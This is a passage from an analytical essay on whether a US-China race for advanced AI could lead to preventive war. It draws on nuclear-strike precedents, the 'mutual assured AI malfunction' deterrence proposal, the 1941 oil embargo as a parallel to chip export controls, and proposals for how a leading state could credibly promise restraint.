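Nuclear programs are the closest precedent for AI, because a government that attacks one is usually trying to stop a sudden shift in power. American officials debated attacking the Soviet program in the 1940s, and the Kennedy administration discussed attacking China's. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, the American envoy at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would join or at least tolerate action against the Chinese program. Khrushchev showed no interest.

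American planners considered air strikes on China's nuclear program and sabotage by teams from Taiwan. But in April 1964 Robert Johnson of the State Department concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the military balance much. He thought a strike would only delay the program and might miss some facilities. President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack that September, and China tested a bomb in October. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but the Chinese used enriched uranium from a plant that the analysts did not think was ready.

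In terms of the formula, Robert Johnson argued that *q*₂ would be close to *q*₁. The United States was so far ahead that a Chinese bomb hardly mattered, which made prevention seem less urgent. This is somewhat reassuring about how a leader with a very wide margin behaves, though officials in 1964 were not worried that China would overtake them.

Israel had a much smaller margin for error in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. The raid took minutes, and Iraq couldn't retaliate effectively. But Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium, and the program's staff grew from several hundred people to about 7,000 over the next decade. International inspectors learned its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. The raid ended one route to a bomb but probably convinced Saddam to pursue another more seriously.

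*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) examines attacks on nuclear programs between 1941 and 2000, as well as attacks that governments seriously considered. It finds that both were more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when their foreign policies diverged, and when the government seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. By those measures, an American attack on a Chinese program is conceivable. But most of the actual attacks took place during wars already under way, and nearly all the targets were in countries without nuclear weapons. Iraq's missile fire at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 was an exception.

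The recent attacks on Iran follow the same pattern, since Iran had no nuclear weapons and neither the 2025 strikes nor the 2026 war settled the future of its nuclear program.

Bombing a weapons program delays it, but the scientists usually survive, and their government then has a stronger reason to want the weapon. This would probably apply to AI too, perhaps more so, since developers can copy a trained model to another site in hours.

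### Whether states would fight over advanced AI

Many writers on this question focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. They also discuss superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all of it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that AGI is unlikely to cause a preventive war. They thought a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

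Their framework, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, has four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The expected shift corresponds to the gap between *q*₁ and *q*₂ in the formula, and the cost corresponds to *d*. The fourth variable matters because a declining state has little to fear from a stronger rival if it expects that rival to leave it alone.

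The risk is low partly because all four variables have to point toward war at the same time. Leaders would have to believe that AGI would quickly transform the balance of power and that the first country to get it would stay ahead. They would also need an attack that worked without unacceptable losses, and the most likely opponents have nuclear weapons.

The formula is also consistent with a stronger motive to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one, because a smaller decline in power is enough to make war worthwhile for a dominant state. Such a state also knows from experience what its monopoly is worth, whereas a state trying to prevent a rival's AGI would have to start a war over a technology that doesn't yet exist and might prove less powerful than expected. The most dangerous moment for the United States might therefore come after it wins the race, when China is about to catch up.

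Beliefs about AI matter a great deal in this framework. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions, and Import AI inferred from it that people who warn governments that AI will be immensely powerful may be giving them a reason to attack. An exercise by the research organization RAND, in which participants advised a simulated US government on a Chinese push for AGI, provides some evidence for this. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who believed in a lasting first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response. Participants in an exercise don't bear the consequences, so real officials might be more cautious.

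Others see more danger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state has built it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing is self-defeating. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and would have good reason to attack it first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike that it hoped wouldn't lead to nuclear war.

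Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack. The rival might not understand what is at stake, the leader might keep its project secret, or the rival might think it could still win the race. They rule out the first because it contradicts the argument's assumptions, and they doubt that anyone could hide so large a project. The third implies that an attack is less likely when the race is close. China would have a reason to keep racing if it were only two months behind, but a reason to attack if it were two years behind and losing ground. This conflicts with Anthropic's view that a close race is the dangerous kind. Both dangers could be real, because Anthropic is mainly worried about careless development, while Katzke and Futerman are mainly worried about war.

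They also argue that superintelligence creates a *trust dilemma*, in which each government most prefers that both hold back and would race only if it expected the other to. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back alone at 1. It should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. But if each valued racing alone at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, it would race whatever it expected of the other. Which case describes the United States and China depends mostly on whether their leaders fear losing control of superintelligence more than they want to own it.

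*The Manhattan Trap* assumes a decisive advantage for the sake of argument, and this assumption is its weakest point. Fearon has since contributed a chapter on AI to a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According to the editors' summary, he argues that AGI would enable neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defense against nuclear attack. If Beijing agreed, it might fear losing Taiwan or its influence in Asia, but not conquest.

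Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that in a crisis, even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same authors, adds that AI could shorten the time available for military decisions, leaving officials less time to call the other side during a false alarm.

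Sarah Kreps, who also worked on the data about nuclear programs, thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer because each side would know where the other stood. That could prevent wars that start from miscalculation, like the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. But Powell's argument implies that such a race could worsen a commitment problem, since doubt would no longer restrain a government that could clearly see its own rapid decline.

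Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race could lead to war, that the United States could lose the race, and that humanity could lose control of AI. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so they advise Washington to work on safety and avoid provoking a race. If they are right about China, the United States still has some influence over how threatening its lead becomes.

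### Mutual assured AI malfunction

One proposal treats the threat of preventive attack as a way to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, forecasts that great powers won't let a rival build superintelligence alone. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes the expected responses as cyberattacks on foreign AI data centers, or even strikes on the computers and power supplies that developers need. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side starts a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

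A nuclear power deters attacks by threatening to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state deters others from racing ahead by threatening to attack their projects before they succeed. This could in principle solve the commitment problem, because a leader that knew it couldn't complete a sudden shift in power would have no reason to attempt one. Debs and Monteiro's reasoning suggests that this would work only if the rival could see the project in time and an attack would harm the rival less than living with the result.

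Critics doubt that either condition holds. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published soon after the proposal, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They add that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Mazarr repeats several of these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

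*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* treats the willingness to strike as mostly a matter of ability, so it matters how much an attacker would have to destroy. Many governments would consider bombing one building if that would stop a rival's AI development, but hardly any would consider an invasion.

A rough calculation supports the critics. A country that lost half its AI computing capacity in an attack would recover in about seven months (ln(2)/ln(3.3) years) if its remaining capacity grew at the recent worldwide rate of 3.3-fold a year. Destroying 90 percent would set the country back nearly two years. If, as Parrack estimates, the United States has about nine times China's computing power, China would have to destroy roughly eight-ninths of the American total to draw level. An attacker could cause longer delays by also hitting chip factories, but the most important ones are in Taiwan and supply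 both sides.

Sabotage takes fewer resources and is easier to deny, so the threat of it is more believable, but it tends to achieve less. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. A hidden attack that spoiled a training run might delay a lab by weeks or months. Saboteurs would have to succeed repeatedly to stop a determined government, even as its defenses improved.

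The proposal's defenders can answer that deterrence doesn't require certainty. A company that expects every large training run to attract sabotage may move more slowly, and governments may prefer a negotiated limit to permanent covert conflict. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) offers some support for this with a series of game models. In the simpler models, the rivals sabotage each other. Adding shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control can create conditions for cooperation, but the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the competition less stable.

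Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States rely on resilience instead. It would make its AI systems harder to disable and prepare to counter a rival's new weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict it. They hope this would give American leaders the most options in the long run, whichever country reached AGI first. In the formula, resilience raises *q*₂ for a state that fears falling behind, which weakens its motive to attack. It also reduces what an attacker could gain. Resilience is therefore one of the few measures that would help in both applications, and it doesn't depend on trusting the other side.

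### Plans for strikes on Chinese data centers

In September 2026 several news sites reported that a former Obama administration official wanted the United States to consider bombing Chinese data centers (e.g. Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, described strikes as a US think tank's recommendation and said critics considered it reckless.

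*Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, published by the Center for a New American Security on August 27, 2026, doesn't recommend strikes in its summary. The nearest recommendation is that Washington hold an exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The summary also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

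The headlines had a basis. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes urges the government to plan for extreme measures, including preventive strikes on data centers, but he also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. Kennedy's officials similarly planned for an attack on China but never carried it out.

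A Chinese official who read about the proposal could still reasonably conclude that influential Americans would consider war to keep their lead, and might decide to disperse China's data centers or make similar plans. Iran already treated data centers as military targets when it bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

Stokes's analysis also weakens the case for striking. He argues that AGI wouldn't automatically make either country dominant. If China reached AGI first but needed years to turn it into wealth and military power, American power would decline slowly, and Washington would have time to respond in other ways. He also recommends tracking how close each country's systems are to AGI, which would help address Mazarr's objection that there is no obvious point at which to attack. But Stokes concedes that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment.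 In that case, officials would have to decide whether to start a war without knowing if it was too early or too late.

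## How rising powers respond to being held back

Rising states usually do better to wait than to fight. Japan's economy grew from 15 percent of the size of America's in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940, according to the figures Monteiro and Debs use, yet Japan attacked the United States in 1941. Monteiro and Debs argue that a weaker state may fight rather than wait if a stronger one can stop its growth. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, which puts China in a position somewhat like Japan's.

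### Why rising states usually wait

Rising and declining powers cooperate more than theories of preventive war suggest, especially early on. Edelstein (2017) explains this in *Over the Horizon* by how much each government cares about the distant future. A declining state faces what he calls a now-or-later dilemma, because it can either spend resources to constrain its rival now or save them and face a stronger rival later. The rising state must choose between demanding what it wants now and waiting until it can get more.

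Suppose constraining a rival would do a government 10 units of harm today, and letting the rival grow would do it 30 units of harm in twenty years. If the government discounts the future at 5 percent a year, the later harm is equivalent to about 11 units today, so it acts now. If it discounts at 10 percent, the later harm is equivalent to about 4.5 units today, so it waits.

Edelstein's cases include Bismarck's Germany, the American rise past Britain, and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. In the 1920s, Britain and Germany cooperated because Britain was too worried about its economy to deal with a German threat that might be years away, and the German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, was willing to delay Germany's demands. Edelstein gave a similar account of recent decades in War on the Rocks. The United States was busy with more immediate threats, China was content to wait, and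 both gained from trade that also helped China build up its armed forces.

In the Modern War Institute's *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, Albert Wolf objects that Edelstein never explains how to measure a leader's time horizon. This is a serious gap, because if we infer that a government was patient from the fact that it waited, we can't then use its patience to explain why it waited. In an interview for Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018), Edelstein also left open whether time horizons belong to states or to their leaders.

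AI could also shorten everyone's time horizons. A Chinese leader who hopes for primacy by mid-century can tolerate a few years of chip shortages, but not if those years decide which country leads.

### Supporting or preying on the leader

A rising state can wait without being friendly. In *Partnership or Predation?*, Shifrinson argues that rising states help a declining power or take advantage of it depending on whether it could be useful against other rivals and how strong its armed forces are.

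| | Declining state has strong forces | Declining state has weak forces |
|---|---|---|
| Useful against other rivals | Bolstering: limited help | Strengthening: extensive help |
| Not useful | Weakening: gradual, cautious undermining | Relegation: an all-out effort to end its great power status |

Shifrinson tests this on the decline of Britain in the late 1940s and of the Soviet Union from the mid-1980s. He argues that the Soviet Union supported Britain until 1947 because it hoped for a partner against the United States. The United States had no such use for the Soviet Union, so it weakened its rival cautiously at first, then pushed for a united Germany within NATO once the Soviet position in Eastern Europe had collapsed.

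Larson, in *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, doubts the first case. In 1945 and 1946 the Soviet Union demanded control of a former Italian colony and a base on the Turkish Straits, both in areas where Britain had been dominant. A Soviet official wrote to Stalin about how to "knock Britain down from her positions." More broadly, Larson argues that outsiders often can't tell whether a state is undermining a rival or just pursuing its own interests, a difficulty that also applies to China.

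China has little need of American help against anyone else, and it faces very strong American forces. If it also sees itself as rising and the United States as declining, the table predicts that it will choose a strategy of weakening, meaning slow pressure that stops well short of war.

### When the rise stalls

Michael Beckley thinks states become most dangerous when they can no longer count on a better future. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), he studied every fast-growing great power of the past 150 years that went through a long economic slowdown. None of them became less ambitious. They still had the strength they had gained from rapid growth, but they had less reason to be patient.

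Beckley's summary, *The Dangers of Peak China* (2023), describes a wide range of responses to economic trouble. After depressions in the 1880s, the United States raised tariffs, built a large navy and seized territory in Latin America and East Asia. Russia sent troops into Manchuria and Korea around 1900. Germany and Japan responded to the crises of the interwar years with wars of conquest. But Japan relied on trade, investment and diplomacy when its postwar boom ended in the 1970s. Beckley attributes the difference partly to open foreign markets, which give a struggling economy a peaceful way to recover, and partly to the type of government, since autocrats can more easily impose the burden of expansion on ordinary people.

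He considers China a high-risk case because it is an autocracy facing rising protectionism. During the 2010s, China's growth rate fell by more than half, while the country tripled its foreign investment, built warships rapidly and fortified disputed reefs in the South China Sea. The chip controls came later, so they can't have caused any of this.

Beckley had made a similar argument in a book with Hal Brands. In *What if China is not rising, making it more dangerous?* (2022), a reviewer for Responsible Statecraft objected that Brands and Beckley rely on one convenient explanation of the wars of 1914 and 1941. Many other explanations have nothing to do with German or Japanese fears of decline. Beckley's finding is also less alarming than it sounds, because he counts everything from lending money abroad to genocide as "expansion".

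Beckley's advice shows how hard it is to decide which economic restrictions on China are too dangerous. He warns that choking China economically without deterring it militarily would be a recipe for disaster, but he supports targeted controls on advanced semiconductors.

### What a state expects from trade

Dale Copeland's theory is the most relevant to export controls. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he argues that a state that depends on trade will remain peaceful as long as it expects the trade to continue. If it expects to lose vital markets or supplies, it becomes more willing to fight. Its efforts to become less dependent may then alarm its trading partner into restricting trade further, a cycle Copeland calls a trade-security spiral.

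Copeland examined 40 periods of great power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991. A review in Responsible Statecraft reports that economic interdependence played a moderate to strong causal role in 30 of them.

Benjamin Fordham makes the most damaging criticism of Copeland, in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016). Copeland's cases are all crises, wars or the years leading up to them, and they leave out long stretches of good relations, such as those between Britain and the United States after the Venezuela crisis of 1895. His data therefore can't show how often a state loses hope of trade and does nothing drastic, which is what a government considering export controls would most want to know.

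### Japan runs out of oil

Time reported in 1941 that Japan imported 93 percent of its oil. About 80 percent of those imports came from the United States, according to Defense Media Network's *The "Noose Around Japan's Neck"*. These figures imply that the United States supplied roughly three-quarters of Japan's oil.

The United States tightened its restrictions on Japan gradually. In January 1940 it ended the two countries' commercial treaty, which left it free to limit trade. That July the president gained the power to ban exports of strategic goods, and bans on aviation fuel, scrap iron and steel followed. Japan could cope for a time because it had stockpiled American materials since 1937, as Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014) explain in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*.

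After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Japan could attack the Soviets from the east or move south toward the oil of the Dutch East Indies. At an imperial conference on July 2, Japan's leaders chose to move south. Japanese forces moved into southern Indochina later that month, and the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil. President Roosevelt had not intended a complete embargo, but the State Department officials who ran the freeze imposed one.

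The embargo gave Japan a deadline. According to the Friar Musings blog post *From Dialogue to War*, the navy warned that by late 1942 or early 1943, about a year and a half after the embargo began, it would be unable to support Japanese forces anywhere in the Pacific. Each month of negotiation used up part of that time.

On September 6, another imperial conference decided to prepare for war by late October while continuing to negotiate, according to JACAR's *The 6th Imperial Conference*, a commentary from Japan's archive of official records. On October 12, the foreign minister, Teijiro Toyoda, told his colleagues there was still room for an agreement, JACAR notes. But many Japanese had come to suspect that Washington was dragging out the talks so that Japan would use up its oil. In late November, the United States asked Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor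 on December 7.

Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model explains why a growing country might expect its chances in a war to get worse. In the model, each unit of industrial capacity needs one unit of raw materials. Suppose a country has a capacity of 10 and a domestic supply of 4 units of materials. In peacetime it imports 6 more and produces 10 units of goods, but under a blockade it can produce only 4. If its capacity doubles to 20 and its domestic supply stays the same, it produces 20 in peacetime but still only 4 under a blockade. If its armed forces depend on those materials, growth adds nothing to its wartime strength, while its rival keeps getting stronger. The country therefore becomes less able to win a war even as its peacetime output rises, which gives it the same motive to fight early that a declining state has.

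A rising power has this motive for war only if a rival can cut off a supply that its armed forces can't fight without. Even then, it may not go to war. Before 1914, about 74 percent of Germany's imports came by sea, where the British navy could stop them, and Germany responded by building a fleet.

The embargo explains the timing of Japan's attack better than it explains Japan's ambitions. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and some of its officers had wanted a self-sufficient empire since seeing Germany blockaded in the First World War. Fordham adds that assassinations had helped put uncompromising men in charge, so different leaders might have accepted American terms. But Washington had to deter the leaders who were in power. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record 2009) concludes that Americans overestimated how well sanctions would deter them and underestimated Japanese fear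 and pride.

### How chips differ from oil

| | Japan and oil, 1941 | China and AI chips since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| If new supplies stop | Stocks run out in about 18 months | Existing chips keep working for years |
| Effect on the armed forces | Ships and aircraft can't move | Most weapons still work |
| Other sources | Mainly conquest | Domestic, smuggled and rented chips |
| Means of retaliating through trade | Few | Rare earths and other minerals |
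| War with the United States | Conventional | Possibly nuclear |

The first row probably matters most. Oil is used up when it's burned, but a data center can use the same chips every day for several years, so China doesn't face a date after which it can't run AI at all.

China's relative position could worsen quickly. If American computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year and China got no new chips, the American advantage would rise from about 7.2 to 1 to about 24 to 1 after one year and 78 to 1 after two. This is an extreme case, since China does get new chips, but it shows that a chip embargo could create something like the deadline Japan faced after the 1941 oil embargo if Chinese leaders came to believe that computing power decides wars.

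AI chips may be coming to resemble oil as a military resource. Anthropic says the Chinese military has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The resemblance will grow if such systems come to matter more in combat.

### What China has done since October 2022

Three weeks before the first controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies. It had previously aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. The change is important in Copeland's theory because it gave Beijing reason not to expect the restrictions to end once China reached a fixed level of technology.

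China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony, and in December 2022 China made its first formal response, a legal complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Monteiro and Debs had argued in 2018 that China's WTO membership would make it costly for the United States to restrict Chinese trade, and so help keep the peace. But the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, so the complaint had little chance of producing a binding ruling.

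Beijing also spent more on making its own chips. Its main investment fund for the industry raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. The 2024 round was 69 percent larger than the 2019 round, but the 2019 round was already 47 percent larger than the first, so it is hard to say how much of the increase was a response to the controls.

Anthropic argues that this money has achieved little. China still can't get the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and can't mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. But *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) quotes analysts who give the United States only 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that is no longer short of computing power. If Chinese leaders believe that forecast, they have a good reason to wait. Both sources oppose selling China more advanced chips,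 and Anthropic competes directly with Chinese labs.

In the meantime Chinese companies have relied partly on smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation of American models. The two governments disagree about the facts and ethics of distillation. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July 2026, Reuters reported in November. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. Anthropic calls it an attack that illicitly extracts American innovations. The technique is common and isn't illegal in itself, but American companies' terms of service forbid customers to use it to build competing models. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one reason among several.

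China's strongest countermeasure is restricting mineral exports. It refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors, missiles and fighter jets. In 2023 it began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In April 2025 it required licenses for seven rare earths in response to new American tariffs. That October, ten days after Washington extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of Chinese companies, Beijing announced much broader rare-earth controls. Treasury Secretary Bessent said China had pointed a "bazooka" at the world's supply chains. China's commerce ministry replied that the controls were lawful licensing rules, not a ban, and that it would approve exports for civilian use. Within weeks, both governments agreed to suspend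 their latest measures for a year.

China can hurt the American economy in a way that Japan could not in 1941, so it could respond to a new restriction within days and get part of it suspended without using military force.

Diplomacy has continued, but without much trust. At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi endorsed "constructive strategic stability," and their governments planned new boards to manage trade and investment. Harding describes reports in July that China's promised purchase of Boeing aircraft was falling apart because Beijing feared depending on technical support that Washington could later cut off. In 2025, Chinese regulators had similarly discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington banned it and then allowed it again. In both cases the United States was willing to sell, but China hesitated because it doubted that the supply would last.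 Copeland would expect this early in a trade-security spiral.

Shifrinson's category of gradual weakening also fits most of this record. Beckley's theory fits less well so far, because China has kept up pressure on its neighbors but has not responded to the controls with a new campaign of expansion.

### Taiwan and the absence of force

China has had no urgent need to use force. Its best models are only months behind US models, its existing chips still work, and it can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. War with the United States could also become nuclear.

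Taiwan could change this calculation, because it manufactures nearly all the advanced chips used for American AI, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. Japan could hope to pump oil from the wells it captured, but a Chinese occupation force would find it much harder to run Taiwan's chip factories. They depend on machines, parts and chemicals from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and they might not survive an invasion. Conquest also doesn't always end a country's dependence on imports. After Germany overran Western Europe in 1940, its enlarged empire needed more imported raw materials than Germany alone had needed.

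Destroying Taiwan's chip factories would be easier for China than using them. If they stopped working, American computing power would grow very slowly, while the factories in mainland China that make Huawei's chips might keep running. The United States would still start with about seven times as much computing power as China, so China would stop the gap from widening but wouldn't close it. China would also lose the many ordinary chips it buys from Taiwan and much of its foreign trade.

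US export controls have slightly reduced what Beijing would lose in a war over Taiwan. When Chinese companies could buy the most advanced Taiwanese chips, a war would have cut off their supply. Now they have already lost legal access to most of those chips.

Beijing wanted Taiwan long before AI chips existed, however, and it may think it can make progress there without fighting. Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" with China, and Harding reported in September 2026 that a White House review was still holding up an arms package worth more than $14 billion. A Chinese leader who expects further concessions has another reason to wait.

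### When controls make war more likely

Controls that widen the American lead add to the risk of war, but probably not by much under the conditions of the past four years. Monteiro and Debs's model implies that restrictions lead to war only if the growth they prevent is worth more than both sides would lose in the war. Chip controls increase the value of the prevented growth, but nuclear weapons make the potential losses enormous.

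The risk would be much higher if China's peaceful alternatives disappeared while AI was becoming essential to winning wars. If the November 2026 crackdown on smuggling, foreign chip rental and distillation succeeds, the US lead may grow as Anthropic hopes, but China will also lose several of the peaceful responses that made its situation different from Japan's. By Beckley's reasoning, a long Chinese economic slump would increase the danger because Beijing would be less confident that waiting would help.

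A rising power's response also depends on the terms for lifting the restrictions. In 1941 Japan could have regained its oil supply only by giving up conquests that its leaders refused to abandon. Washington hasn't told China what would get it unrestricted access to advanced chips. If Chinese leaders conclude that nothing would be enough, they have less to gain from restraint, although they could still keep building their own chips.

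## Whether a leading state can bind itself

A weaker state has little reason to trust a leading state's promise if the leader could break it without penalty after growing stronger. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argued that leading states have sometimes solved this problem by accepting limits on their own power.

### The bargain after 1945

In Ikenberry's account, a state that wins a major war can dominate the others, withdraw, or build institutions meant to last after its power has peaked. Building institutions limits its freedom of action somewhat. In return, weaker states accept its leadership, so it spends less on enforcement, and rules that suit it may survive its decline. The weaker states get some protection against both domination and abandonment.

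Ikenberry says that such institutions lower the returns to power, the lasting gains a state can make from being strong at one moment. In the earlier example from Powell's model, a state whose chance of winning would fall from 40 to 20 percent expected 0.32 from fighting now and could not do as well by waiting. If rules guaranteed it 40 percent of the prize in every later period, waiting would be worth at least 0.36, so the state would have no reason to fight.

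Ikenberry's main case is the United States after 1945. Washington put its troops in Europe under a joint command, shared votes in the new financial institutions, and kept its political system open enough that foreign governments could learn its plans and lobby against them. He thinks this openness makes democracies better at this kind of bargain, and that a wide gap in power makes the bargain more attractive because the leader has more to preserve and other states have more to fear.

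The limits constrained the United States somewhat. When France left NATO's military command in 1966 and told American forces to leave the country, they did. The Soviet army, by contrast, invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 after their governments broke with Soviet policy.

But the United States made the bargain with allies, who also feared the Soviet Union and wanted American protection. It built much of the postwar order against the Soviet Union, its main rival. The case is therefore better evidence that Washington could reassure Germany or Japan about its AI lead than that it could reassure China.

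### When the leader changes its mind

Realists think Ikenberry has cause and effect reversed. John Mearsheimer's 1994 article *The False Promise of International Institutions* argues that institutions mostly reflect the balance of power and have little independent effect on what states do. On this view, Washington accepted limits after 1945 because they restricted it little. It kept a veto in the UN Security Council, and the North Atlantic Treaty obliges each member to take only the action "it deems necessary" in response to an attack on another member.

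The United States has also ignored limits that became inconvenient. Nixon ended the exchange of dollars for gold without consulting the other governments that relied on it. George W. Bush invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorization. More recently, Washington disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals body by blocking the appointment of new judges. Keohane's point that institutions are easier to keep than to create offers little reassurance here, because the member that wants to leave is the one the others are least able to punish.

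Ikenberry's defenders can answer that the United States lost money and military help by breaking the rules. Other governments paid most of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had authorized, but relatively little of the cost of the 2003 invasion, and Turkey refused to let American troops attack from its territory. This suggests that institutions made acting alone more expensive and difficult but did not prevent it. They constrain the leader in this way only while it needs other countries' money, bases and cooperation, and a large enough AI lead might reduce that need.

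### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider an extreme version of this problem, in which other governments believe that the United States will soon have AI powerful enough to get its way on everything indefinitely, perhaps even by overcoming nuclear deterrence. Patell and Guest call this a *decisive strategic advantage* and doubt that it is possible, but a rival that believed it was coming might start a preventive war. They ask how the United States could show that it would not use such an advantage to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling."

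They see two main difficulties. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Intentions can also change, since a new president may want different things, and so may the same president once domination becomes possible.

The paper adapts a standard signaling model to compare promises. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 from trampling its rival, a restrained one would gain nothing, and either would lose 40 in a preventive war. The government can try to reassure the rival by spending 20 up front, for example on a peaceful gesture, or by posting a bond of 120 that it loses only if it tramples the rival.

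| | Result if the government holds back | Result if an aggressive government tramples |
|---|---|---|
| Spends 20 up front | −20 | 80 |
| Posts a bond of 120 | 0 | −20 |

The rival can't learn whether a government is aggressive by seeing it spend 20, because either kind would spend 20 to avoid losing 40 in a war. A bond doesn't reveal this either, but it still works if it is worth more than the government would gain by taking advantage of the rival, because then even an aggressive government does better by holding back.

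A country that breaks a public promise damages its reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this is enough to deter the United States from breaking one. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited. Other governments usually punish a state that breaks its promises by refusing to make deals with it later, but a state with a decisive advantage could ignore that.

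They consider escrow one of the more promising costly signals. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive US government might try to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

Keeping the deposit large enough is a harder problem. If the United States put half its chips abroad, kept all its new ones at home, and expanded its total capacity 3.3-fold a year, the recent worldwide rate, the deposit would fall to 15 percent of the total after one year and under 5 percent after two. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit over time, or using something that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. They concede that Washington is very unlikely to agree to any such arrangement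 today.

A stronger assurance would make it impossible for the leading state to trample its rivals. Developers might build AI systems that lack the necessary abilities, or that refuse to help even when the government orders them to. Convincing a rival of this would be very hard. Nobody yet knows how to make models refuse reliably, and the rival would also have to rule out a secret model in a secret data center. Even a model that was harmless itself might help scientists invent a weapon, or help engineers build a less restricted successor.

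Limits on particular weapons may be easier to check. A missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, which requires it only to track its own position. A weapon that fires only in response to an attack has to detect one, and both its owner and its target would have reasons to fool it.

The measures that Washington could begin now are more ordinary. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The Pentagon could let more members of Congress see its most secret programs, and Congress could take more control over first strikes. The details of any new law would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers, for example, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. It could have missed an AI-run cyberattack that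 was over in an hour. Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. They also warn that new rules for AI weapons could alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons are on the way.

### Why partial reassurance may be enough

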